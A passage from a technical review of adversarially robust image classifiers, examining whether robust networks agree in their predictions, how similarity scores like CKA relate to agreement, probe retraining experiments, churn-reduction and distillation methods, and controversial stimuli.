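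For the remaining inputs, at least one model fails somewhere in the neighbourhood, and the definition of robustness doesn't require the two to give the same answer. It also doesn't constrain predictions in almost all of the space between training images. Two ImageNet photographs whose colour values typically differ by a quarter of the full range are about 97 apart in L2 distance. Neighbourhoods of radius 3 around them cover about 6% of the straight line between them, and a decision boundary can cross the rest anywhere. A new photograph will usually fall outside these neighbourhoods, so two networks can be perfectly robust on every training image and still classify it differently.

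### Optimal robust classifiers

Robust networks might still converge if there were a single best robust classifier and better training brought every network closer to it. For ordinary classification, the ideal is the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input to its most probable class. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, study how the robust ideal relates to it when there are two classes. If $A$ is the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to class 1, and $y$ is 0 or 1, the optimal robust classifier minimizes

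$$J_\varepsilon(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\left|\mathbf{1}_A(x+\delta)-y\right|\right]$$

An optimal robust classifier minimizes the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause an error. Morris and Murray prove that these classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier as the attacker's maximum perturbation ε shrinks to zero, if the Bayes classifier is essentially unique. Within any bounded region, consider the set of points that each classifier assigns to a given class. The largest distance from a point in one classifier's set to the nearest point in the other's goes to zero. Earlier proofs had shown only that the volume on which the two classifiers differ goes to zero, which would still allow small regions of disagreement far from the boundary. Any two optimal robust classifiers must therefore be close to each other when ε is small enough.

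The theorem doesn't show that trained networks agree at large ε, because it concerns a limit in which robustness disappears and the common solution is the ordinary Bayes classifier. It also assumes that the learner has access to the full data distribution, can choose any classifier, and minimizes errors directly. A real network learns from a finite set of images, can represent only some classifiers, and is trained to minimize a smoother loss, for which training may not reach the optimum.

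The proved rate of convergence is also too slow to be useful for photographs. It is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so even when $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ is about 0.9999. Morris and Murray expect, but have not proved, that the true rate is proportional to $\varepsilon$ itself.

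At a fixed ε, optimal robust classifiers may disagree. Frank gives an example with two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width, centred at different points on a line. If ε is less than half the distance between the centres, the only optimal classifier has its boundary midway between them. If ε is larger, a classifier that always chooses the first class and one that always chooses the second are both optimal, but they disagree about every input. The small networks of Mądry and colleagues that gave every picture the same class were an extreme case of this behaviour.

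Optimal classifiers can also disagree when neither is trivial. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The positive class has a probability of 25% to the left of zero and 75% to the right. For any ε up to one third, a classifier that predicts the positive class to the right of its boundary is optimal if the boundary is anywhere between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.3, the accuracies are as follows.

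| Position of the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 52.5% |

Moving the boundary to the right protects more negative inputs from the attacker but exposes just as many positive ones, so robust accuracy stays the same. The first and last classifiers disagree on 30% of inputs, although both are optimal and equally accurate by either measure. In this example, the largest possible disagreement between two optimal classifiers equals ε, so a stronger attack allows more disagreement.

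A third example shows why robust training can leave some clean predictions undetermined. One class occupies a strip from −1/4 to 1/4, and the other class surrounds it and is much more common. With ε = 1/8, an optimal classifier can assign the middle half of the strip to either class. That region is too narrow for an input inside it to be safe from attack, so classifying its clean inputs correctly doesn't raise robust accuracy. One optimal classifier gets them right and has 95% clean accuracy, another gets them wrong and has 90%, and both have 90% robust accuracy.

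These examples show that robustness can fail to determine a single answer, but not that it usually does. They are one-dimensional and have only two classes, and Frank also describes a distribution for which the optimal robust classifier is unique at every ε. A loss is adversarially consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the adversarial error to its minimum. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a convex loss is consistent in this sense exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique, apart from harmless differences like those in the strip. When several substantially different classifiers are optimal, minimizing a convex loss may therefore lead to none of them. Whether this result extends to more than two classes is an open problem.

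### Different features with a CKA of 0.9999

Similar representations might still seem to guarantee similar predictions where robustness does not. The following example shows how badly this can fail. Two models each have two features. The first feature, $u$, is the same in both and has variance 100. The second feature has variance 1 and is independent in the two models, so call it $v$ in model A and $v'$ in model B. Both are equally likely to be positive or negative. The only covariance between the models comes from $u$, so

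$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx 0.9999$$

Suppose each classification layer ignores $u$ and chooses the class from the sign of the second feature. The signs of $v$ and $v'$ match on 50% of inputs, so the models agree no more often than they would by chance.

Both models can still be reasonably accurate. If the correct class is the sign of $v+v'$, each model is right on 75% of inputs, and they are never both wrong on the same input. Their agreement rate of 50% is therefore the lowest possible for two models with these accuracies, even though their CKA is almost 1.

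Other scores would suggest different degrees of similarity. The Procrustes similarity, scaled as in the 2025 re-test, is about 0.93. The average correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which weights every independent direction equally, is 0.5. With 10,000 images and bell-shaped features, the two models would share few of an image's ten nearest neighbours, because so many images would have nearly the same $u$ that the second feature would decide which are closest.

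Much of the variance in a trained network's penultimate layer probably separates classes, so such an extreme case is unlikely. A milder version is plausible on ImageNet. The features that separate animals from vehicles could account for most of the variance, while much smaller differences separate one breed of dog from another. Two networks could then have a high CKA and still make different predictions for many breeds.

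### Identical features with different boundaries

Two models can disagree even if their features are identical. Suppose both represent every input by the same two numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the centre. Each model separates two classes with a straight line through the centre, but one line is rotated 30 degrees from the other.

The models disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover 60 of the 360 degrees, so the disagreement is

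$$\frac{2\times 30}{360}\approx 16.7\%$$

CKA is 1, and every other score that compares only the representations is also perfect. If the correct boundary lies midway between the two lines, each model is about 91.7% accurate, so neither has to be a poor classifier.

How often the models disagree depends on how many inputs lie in the wedges. If the inputs formed two tight clusters far from both lines, the models could agree on all of them. If the inputs were crowded around the lines, the models could disagree on far more than 16.7% of them. CKA would be 1 in all these cases.

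The same point holds when there are many classes. Suppose each score in model B differs from the corresponding score in model A by at most $\Delta$. If A's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than $2\Delta$, B must predict the same class, because that highest score can fall by at most $\Delta$ and any other score can rise by at most $\Delta$. The models can therefore disagree only on inputs where A's top two scores differ by $2\Delta$ or less.

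Robust networks could have more similar features yet agree less often if more images have a small lead, which is the gap between the top two class scores. In an invented example, two ordinary networks have scores that differ by at most 1, and 15% of images have a lead of 2 or less, so the networks can disagree on at most 15% of images. Two robust networks have scores that differ by at most 0.8, but 30% of images have a lead of 1.6 or less, so the limit on their disagreement is 30%. Measuring the leads at each training ε could test whether this happens in real robust networks.

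Distance from a boundary can also be measured in the space of images. The gap between a model's clean and robust accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of an error. For the ordinary ResNet-50 described earlier, this share is about half at ε = 0.25. Adversarial training moves boundaries away from many images, but different networks can still put their boundaries in different places.

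### CKA as an average over many tasks

CKA has a precise connection with linear predictions, which helps to explain the first example. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a target $z$ that gives one number for each image. For each of two representations, $X$ and $Y$, they find the linear readout that best matches the target, subject to a penalty on large weights. They then measure how well the two readouts align:

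$$\langle Xw^*,\,Yv^*\rangle = z^\top K_XK_Y z$$

Here $w^*$ and $v^*$ are the best weights, and $K_X$ and $K_Y$ contain the similarity between every pair of images in each representation. Linear CKA is the average of this alignment over random targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The target values for the images are independent and have equal variance.

A high CKA therefore means that optimal readouts agree on average over a very broad set of tasks, but they may still disagree on a particular task. In the first example, the two readouts agree perfectly if the target is the shared feature $u$. If the target is $v$, their alignment is zero because model B's features contain no information about $v$. This barely affects the average because the penalty gives more weight to directions with high variance, and $u$ contributes 10,000 times as much as $v$.

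Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the tasks on which two representations align best and worst. The largest and smallest alignments are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$. In the first example, the smallest is zero. Reporting it next to the average would show that representations with a high CKA can still fail completely to align on some task, but not whether the classifier depends on that task.

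The Procrustes distance is stricter. If it is small after suitable scaling, the average distance between the two readouts must also be small. A small average distance implies a small Procrustes distance only when the representations differ in a few directions, because many small differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance without much effect on the average readout. Neither result gives an agreement rate for classifiers, which Harvey and colleagues leave to future work. They analyse linear regression, where a small change in a readout causes a small error, whereas a small change in a classifier's scores can give a different class the highest score and so change the prediction.

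### Theories that separate features from decisions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the relationship exactly for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

where $W_1x$ is its representation and $W_2$ converts this into the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the representation but leaves the output the same. This can stretch some features and shrink others, so scores such as CKA can change greatly. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ can change the function without affecting the representation at all. Similar features and similar functions can each occur without the other.

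Braun and colleagues then asked which solutions cope best with noise. If random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ affects each input value, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}$$

The effect of random noise in the input depends on the product $W_2W_1$, and therefore on the function, but not on how the function is divided between the two layers, so robustness to this noise cannot force representations to match. Noise in the weights favours solutions that keep both the representation and the output weights small. These solutions all arrange the training inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation or reflection, so robustness to changes in the weights can force representations to match.

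The result concerns random noise, but the argument about the function also applies to adversarial attacks, because the loss in adversarial training depends only on the outputs for the original and altered images. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same adversarial loss at every ε, whatever their hidden features. If robust networks develop similar representations, something besides the attack must determine which of the possible representations of a function a network learns. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights could do this, and developers of robust networks often use such methods.

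Non-linear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the network's predicted classes to stay the same for the whole training set. This shows how much a representation can change without affecting those decisions, but the solution was deliberately constructed, and ordinary training would be unlikely to find it.

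Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This result appears to contradict the separation of features and decisions. They call two representations representationally similar if both contain exactly the same information about the input, so that neither adds anything to the other. Two representations are functionally similar if the same is true of their information about the task label. If the input determines the label, representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the label. The reverse need not hold, because two representations can share everything relevant to the label but keep different irrelevant details.

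The apparent contradiction comes from different definitions. In the proof, "similarity" means exact equivalence, not a high score, and "functional" refers to what the best possible classification layers could predict, not what the trained layers do predict. Almudévar and Ortega note that actual classification layers may give different predictions even when the condition holds. Braun and colleagues, by contrast, count any change in the output as a change in function.

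Each of the two worked cases violates one of these conditions. In the first, both classification layers can be the best available for their own features, but the features are not equivalent because $v$ cannot be recovered from model B. A linear conversion of B's features would still explain 99% of the variance in A's, so the missing 1% can contain all the information that matters. In the second case, the features are equivalent, but the two classification layers cannot both be the best possible. If they were, they would choose the same class wherever one class is more probable than the other.

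The proof also holds when the converters are restricted, for example to linear functions, provided that the conversion between the two representations loses no information and that applying one permitted function after another always gives another permitted function. The proof's two main conditions are harder to satisfy with robust networks. Their features are similar but not identical, and adversarial training fits the classification layer to attacked images, so that layer may not be the best one for ordinary photographs.

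Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory with 58 vision models and 12,459 comparisons between layers. They stitched models together and called a pair highly similar in function if the stitched model kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. The probability that a pair met this threshold approached 1 as its representational similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low representational similarity also met it. Accuracy is an imperfect test of whether models make the same predictions, because a stitched model could keep the same accuracy while making its errors on different images.

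Their work also suggests where disagreements should occur. Functional similarity on a detailed task guarantees functional similarity on any coarser task whose labels follow from the detailed ones. On CIFAR-100, the similarity scores for 20 broad groups were almost always at least as high as those for the 100 individual classes. If robust ImageNet networks share broad features but differ in fine ones, they should agree much more often on "dog" than on the breed. Measuring agreement at both levels would show whether much of their disagreement comes from fine distinctions.

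### A case for convergence from harder tasks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formalizes the argument that harder tasks should make networks more alike because they leave fewer solutions for a network of a given size. It measures difficulty at each layer by the smallest number of non-linear units a successful network can use there. If linear conversions match two networks exactly at two neighbouring layers, at least that many units in the earlier layer of one network must correspond to individual units in the other, apart from a change of scale. If every unit is needed, the whole layer matches unit by unit.

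Their second result is that if minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task are linearly similar at the last layer, they are also linearly similar at earlier layers. This could support the modified universality hypothesis, since robust classification is harder than ordinary classification. Cianfarani and colleagues found that robust training seems to use up more of a network's capacity, which also fits, because a network with little spare capacity is closer to minimal.

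These assumptions are strong, however. Large networks usually have many more units than they need, and Braun and colleagues show how spare units allow different representations of the same function. More importantly for predictions, the second result assumes similarity at the last layer and derives similarity in the earlier ones. It can't show that robust networks with similar features must produce matching outputs, because it comes close to assuming that the outputs match. Even if a linear map converts one network's class scores exactly into another's, the two networks could give different classes the highest score. The theory is therefore better evidence that successful networks share features than that they make the same decisions.

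### How well similarity scores track outputs in practice

Extreme examples and exact theorems don't show how useful similarity scores are for typical networks. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores on models for images, language and graphs (data about connected items). One of its six tests used groups of ten models that differed only in their random seed. The researchers reported the rank correlation, across pairs of models, between the similarity of their last hidden layers and the difference between their outputs. The correlation would be 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order.

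The tested scores included the four from the 2025 re-test of robust networks. The results below are correlations with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, signed so that higher is better. The image model is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet100, the language model is BERT, and the graph model is GraphSAGE.

| Similarity score | Images | Language | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
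| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Representation Topology Divergence | −0.18 | 0.33 | −0.14 |

For images, even the best of these four is a weak guide, since its rank correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks. Soft correlation matching, which pairs up individual features, did better at 0.45, but no score was best across all tests and types of data. Nearest-neighbour overlap was the best choice for vision models overall, which gives some support for including it in the re-test.

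The correlations could be low even if outputs depend heavily on representations. Networks that differ only in their seed may all be about equally similar, which would make the pairs hard to rank with any score. The outputs also depend on the classification layers, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that a test based on predictions can't separate differences in those layers from differences in the representation. The models in this test were not adversarially trained, so the correlations could be different for robust networks.

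Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found much higher correlations with a more varied group of 19 vision models. They compared the models' behaviour on 20 image datasets, using several measures that included error consistency and patterns of confusion between classes. The average correlation with behaviour was 0.70 for Procrustes and 0.66 for CKA, but only 0.22 for CCA and 0.30 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear transformation of one model's features predicts the other's.

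The results differ from ReSi's partly because Bo and colleagues included untrained networks, which differ greatly from trained ones in both features and behaviour. A score can reach a high correlation by separating trained from untrained networks, even if it can't distinguish between two good classifiers. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons were coarse and did not fully explore smaller differences, such as those between random starts. They also trained a new linear readout on each model's features and measured the behaviour of that readout. This removes differences between the original classification layers, a possible cause of disagreement among robust networks.

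CCA's result is low even though CCA would have detected the difference in the first worked case. It gives every independent direction equal weight, so it detects a decisive feature with low variance, but it also gives weight to many directions that no classifier uses. CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, so it can miss a decisive feature whose variance is low. Neither score takes account of the classification layer, so neither can show which small differences will affect a decision.

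Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), as described by Bo and colleagues, removed principal components (the main directions of variation) from representations and checked whether similarity scores changed when the removal affected performance. CKA can fail this test. In the first worked case, deleting $v$ from model A reduces its accuracy from 75% to chance, but the CKA between the original and damaged representations is still 0.99995. Cloos and colleagues (2024) optimized artificial data to resemble recordings of brain activity and found that CKA and linear predictivity could both be high even when the artificial data did not encode the variables needed for the task.

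The same problem may affect comparisons of language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studies models with similar representations but different reasoning. It compares 14 models, or 91 pairs, mainly by applying CKA to their activations at the last token of the input. It groups problems by how many models solve them, and separates the layers before and after the point where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct. Two models with a high CKA could still differ in low-variance features that their answers depend on.

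## Experiments that locate the source of disagreement

Klabunde and colleagues ran two further tests on their ε = 3 ImageNet networks to find out why networks with similar features make different predictions. They concluded that the disagreement probably starts in the classification layer, but the tests support this less firmly than it first appears.

### Splitting the images by agreement

Two networks can have nearly identical features for the images they classify alike and very different features for the rest, and a single similarity score for the whole set of images can hide this. To check for it, Klabunde and colleagues divided the images for each pair of networks by whether the two agreed, then computed their four similarity scores for each group.

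Contrary to what Klabunde and colleagues expected, CKA, Procrustes similarity and Representation Topology Divergence, which all compare the overall arrangement of the images, showed *greater* similarity on the images with conflicting predictions. Only nearest-neighbour overlap was lower there, and the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten. They judged these differences too small to explain the disagreement, and left open why the other three measures showed greater similarity.

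Group size may partly explain this, since CKA tends to be higher with fewer images. For two unrelated representations, each with $D$ equally variable features, CKA on $N$ images is about $D/(N+D)$. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, that gives 0.23 for 7,000 agreeing images and 0.41 for 3,000 disagreeing ones. Real features vary mostly in a few directions, so the actual inflation would be much smaller. Matching the groups in size would have removed this effect from the comparison, but Klabunde and colleagues do not mention doing so.

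The two groups also contain different kinds of images. Networks probably disagree most about pictures with weak evidence for any class, such as a distant dog of uncertain breed. Suppose two networks share a broad feature with variance 10, and each also has a fine feature of its own. If the fine features have variance 5 on clear pictures, CKA is 100/125, or 0.80. If their variance falls to 2 on unclear pictures, CKA rises to 100/104, or 0.96, even if the fine features still determine the predicted class.

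A more basic problem is that none of the four scores changes when a representation is replaced by its mirror image. The two models from the previous section with a CKA of 0.9999 share one high-variance feature, but each chooses the class from the sign of a second, unrelated feature. If the second features take only the values 1 and −1, they are identical on inputs where the models agree, and CKA is 1. On inputs where the models disagree, one second feature is the negative of the other, so the representations are mirror images and CKA is again 1. The other three scores would also be perfect in both groups. Yet the disagreement comes entirely from the features, because each model already has the best classification layer for its own features.

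A better version of the test would find a single rotation that aligns the two networks on all the images, and then measure how far apart each image's two representations remain. Even then, an average could miss small shifts that change predictions. Suppose an image's top two scores differ by 0.2, and the weights for those two classes differ by a vector of length 2. Moving the representation by 0.1 in the right direction would produce a tie. If the representation has length 20, that is a change of 0.5%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new representations is about 0.99999.

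The split therefore makes it unlikely that disagreements come from a group of images with very different features. It does not rule out small differences near a decision boundary, which are the most likely to change a prediction.

### Replacing the classification layer

For the second test, Klabunde and colleagues froze each network's features and replaced its classification layer with a linear probe, a randomly initialized linear layer. They trained the probes on ordinary ImageNet images for 30 epochs with the Adam optimizer.

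The probes were less accurate on clean images than the original layers, and they lost some robustness. Most pairs of probes still agreed more often than the original layers of either robust or ordinary networks, even though lower accuracy usually reduces agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included the ResNet-18 probe, which performed poorly.

This shows that the features of robust networks can support more agreement than the original layers produce. It doesn't show that those layers caused the disagreement, because a change in one part of a network can compensate for a difference in another. In the extreme case, layers that always predicted "tabby cat" would agree on every image, regardless of the features. The probes are nothing like that, but a gain in agreement that comes with a loss of accuracy should be examined further.

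Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classification layers had too few training steps to converge on similar solutions after their input features stabilised. Earlier work had found that layers nearer the input generally settle before those nearer the output, so the classification layer would receive stable features only late in training. The finding of Cianfarani and colleagues that later layers settle more slowly in robust training fits this account. So does the training schedule, which lasts 90 epochs and cuts the learning rate to a tenth after every 30, leaving it at a hundredth of its original value for the last 30. However, the probes were trained for only 30 epochs in total, the same length as that final stage.

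### Other reasons why the probes might agree

An earlier experiment makes the probes' loss of accuracy look odd. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, also retrained the classification layers of Salman and colleagues' networks on clean images, but for only 15 epochs. At ε = 3, clean accuracy went up:

| | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, retrained |
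|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.1% | 55.1% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.8% | 64.1% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 66.9% | 67.5% | 41.7% | 37.7% |

The 2025 probes were therefore not the best clean classifiers for their features. They had either not converged or had overfitted the training images. This complicates the explanation that the original layers had not converged, because the probes that replaced them may not have converged either.

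Unfinished training could explain the agreement. Gradient descent tends to fit the directions with the most variance first, so undertrained probes may rely on the broad features that robust networks share and make little use of the finer ones on which they differ. The probes would then be less accurate and agree more, which is what happened. Adam weakens this tendency by rescaling each weight's step, so this explanation needs to be tested. If it is right, agreement should fall as the probes become more accurate.

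The probes also learned from clean images, whereas the original layers learned from attacked ones. Carletti and colleagues found that this difference has a larger effect as ε rises. Retraining on clean images raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.03 points at ε = 0.5 and 2.57 points at ε = 5, but lowered its robust accuracy by 1.1 and 5.7 points, respectively. The best layer for attacked images apparently differs more from the best layer for clean ones as ε rises. If robust training leaves some clean predictions undetermined, as in Frank's examples, each network may make them differently. Training on clean images would determine those predictions, but training the original layers longer on attacked images would not.

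Researchers disagree about how much robustness survives when only the last layer is retrained. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that retraining the final block of a robust CIFAR-10 network slightly increased its robustness. Carletti and colleagues point out that this result came from a single model. In their own test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained at ε = 3, robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. Retraining more of the network on clean images can reduce robustness further. In *Feature Purification* (2020), a ResNet-34 had 0% robust accuracy when its lower layers kept their robust weights and the layers above them were trained on clean images.

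Freezing the features might also help by making the training problem convex, so that a linear layer trained on them cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training a whole network has no such guarantee, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models can then disagree even if they learned from the same data. Convexity would remove some of this randomness, but it does not require clean images. Adversarial training of the last layer alone is also convex, provided that the attack finds the true maximum, because the loss is convex in the layer's weights for any fixed perturbation and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Convexity also does not explain why *different* networks agree, because each has its own features and therefore its own loss function.

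All the probes shared one training recipe, and the original networks' recipes were also nearly identical to one another. The probes' recipe could therefore explain the gain in agreement only if it influenced the solution more strongly than the original recipes did, for instance by stopping training too early.

The biggest gap is in the comparison itself. Klabunde and colleagues compare probes on robust features with the original layers of both robust and ordinary networks, but do not report any probes on *ordinary* features. Retraining the last layer might make any group of networks agree more, in which case the result would have little to do with robustness. Several inexpensive controls would help to separate these explanations:

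| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Train the same probes on the features of ordinary networks | A similar gain would mean that the effect is not specific to robust networks |
| Train probes on attacked images, with the features frozen | A similar gain would rule out clean training as the main cause |
| Continue adversarial training of the original layers, with the features frozen | Rising agreement would support the explanation that they ran out of time |
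| Tune the probes until their clean accuracy matches that of Carletti and colleagues | A fall in agreement would point to unfinished training |
| Train several probes on each network from different starting weights | Disagreement between them would show how far they are from the single best solution |

### Methods for making models agree

Companies that update their models often have a practical reason to reduce disagreement, or churn. A new model that changes many predictions can disrupt systems built around the old one, even if it is slightly more accurate. *Reducing Model Jitter* (2022) describes two common remedies besides ensembling:

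- **Distillation** trains a "student" model on the predictions of a "teacher".
- **Co-distillation** trains two or more models side by side, and each also learns from the predictions of the others.

Distillation suits updates because the old model can be the teacher. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) proves that distilling from the old model is equivalent to minimizing the new model's loss under a limit on churn. Co-distillation needs no existing model, and only one of the models trained together has to be deployed. However, *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) warns that training the models to agree can make the deployed one less accurate. Co-distillation also does not make models more confident, so the top classes may remain nearly tied on many inputs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* therefore combines it with a penalty on unconfident predictions.

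Ensembling $M$ independently trained networks divides the variance of their probabilities by $M$, so an ensemble of five removes 80% of it. This takes more computation, and *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) points out that both the old and the new model have to be ensembles. It also points out that most of the reduction in churn comes from the ensembles' higher accuracy.

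*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) describes ensembles that abstain when their members are too divided. If each ensemble gives an answer other than the most common one with probability at most α, and abstains on at most a share β of inputs, two such ensembles disagree with probability at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$. With both at 5%, that guarantees only 80% agreement, but the experiments found no disagreement, although some inputs got no answer.

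These methods were developed mainly for ordinary models, and they can damage robust ones. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven public CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. It counted negative flips, which are images that an old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. It also counted robustness negative flips, where an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one.

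In one case, replacing a network with another lowered the share of images on which an attack succeeded from 41.55% to 40.65%. The attack started to succeed on 6.3% of images and stopped succeeding on 7.2%. Two networks with nearly the same robust accuracy can thus be robust on noticeably different images.

Angioni and colleagues then tested three ways to reduce these flips on ten replacements. Positive-congruent training (PCT) keeps the new model's scores close to the old model's, especially on images that the old one classified correctly. PCAT does the same with attacked images. Their own method, RCAT, also uses attacked images, but it keeps the new model close to a more robust network everywhere and close to the old one only where the old one resists the attack. The average changes, in percentage points, compared with simply swapping the models were:

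| | Clean accuracy | Negative flips | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | +4.6 | −1.6 | −15.1 | +11.1 |
| PCAT | +2.6 | −1.1 | −4.4 | +2.2 |
| RCAT | +1.6 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

PCT trains on clean images and, like retraining the last layer on clean images, improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. RCAT avoids most of that loss of robustness but does little to reduce robustness negative flips, which averaged 4.9% before any of these methods was applied.

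Distillation from a robust teacher can make students much more consistent, but the effect depends heavily on the teacher. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with several public robust networks as teachers and measured how much the students' predictions under attack varied with the training data. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained students with ten random seeds each and counted the training images that all ten got right or all ten got wrong. For the remaining images, the result depended on the seed. Both papers appear to use the same teachers, which are named after the first authors of the papers that introduced them.

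| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's variance under attack | Images that depend on the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.006 | 11% |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 44.1% | 0.083 | 30% |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 41.1% | 0.306 | 31% |

Under standard adversarial training without a teacher, predictions on 31% of images depended on the random seed. Training with the Chen teacher cut this share by almost two thirds, while training with the Gowal teacher made no difference. The student trained with the most robust teacher was among the least robust.

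The 2025 paper traces the problem to overconfident teachers. As Lee and Chung mixed more of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's predictions, making those predictions more confident, the students' variance rose steadily. The 2026 paper proposes a mechanism and proves it for a two-layer network. Some images are too hard for a small student to learn robustly, and the student tends to memorize noise when the teacher is confident about those images but not when the teacher is unsure.

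Chance alone can cause a lot of disagreement between robust networks. Ten networks shared an architecture and training method, but for 31% of the images, some of them classified the image correctly and others didn't. Any two of them would differ on fewer images. The low counts also suggest that Lee and Chung tested the images under attack, where predictions are probably less stable than on clean photographs.

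Some of the added consistency is agreement on errors. With the Chen teacher, the share of images that all ten ResNet-18 students misclassified rose from 17% to 21%. For the much larger WRN-34-10, the share that depended on the seed fell from 52% to 8%, but the share that was always misclassified rose from 5% to 19%.

Simpler changes to training can also help. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, stopping adversarial training early reduced variance but slightly increased bias, while widening the network reduced variance without reducing bias. But larger networks are not always more consistent. In the 2026 counts, under standard adversarial training, 27% of images had outcomes that depended on the seed for the small MobileNet-V2, compared with 52% for WRN-34-10. The two results are hard to compare because Yu and colleagues measured probabilities on clean test images and trained their networks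 on different data.

Greater agreement may also make a system easier to attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an attack on one model will not work on another that disagrees with it on the attacked inputs. An organization with several equally accurate models can therefore switch models after an attack, or rotate between them beforehand. If it has trained them all to give the same answers, switching will probably protect it less.

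## Images constructed to make robust models disagree

Researchers can use optimization to construct images on which two robust models disagree. These images can expose differences that never appear in a test set.

### Why a test set can hide disagreement

The minimum agreement described earlier is high when both classifiers are very accurate. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, studied two robust MNIST digit classifiers with error rates of 1.47% and 1.07%. These networks must agree on at least 97.5% of test digits, even if they recognise digits in completely different ways.

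Test images can also hide differences between networks because useful clues tend to occur together. In an example from Golan and colleagues, owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while photographers with professional cameras take most pictures of wild animals. A network could learn to distinguish pets from wild animals by traces of the camera. Its answers on test photographs would mostly match those of a network that relies on the animals' appearance, and the two would differ only on unusual pictures, such as a phone snapshot of a lion.

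The same problem arises with models of hearing. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that ordinary and adversarially robust models make nearly identical predictions of how the brain responds to natural sounds. The researchers therefore synthesized sounds for which the predictions differ.

Robust ImageNet networks make enough errors that they disagree on many ordinary photographs. But these photographs can't show how the networks respond to combinations of features that rarely occur together.

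### Controversial stimuli on small images

A controversial stimulus is an input that two models confidently assign to different classes. If the image has only one correct class, at least one model must be wrong, so the image is an adversarial example for that model. An adversarial example is not always a controversial stimulus, because it can fool both models in the same way. Researchers can construct a controversial stimulus without knowing its correct class.

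To find one, Golan and colleagues choose a class $y_A$ for model A and a different class $y_B$ for model B, and score each image by

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(y_A\mid x),\;p_B(y_B\mid x)\}$$

The score is high only if both models are confident in their assigned classes. The version used in the experiments also requires each model to give a low probability to the other's class, because these models could detect several classes in one image. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the score, with no limit on the total change. Images with a score of at least 0.75 count as controversial.

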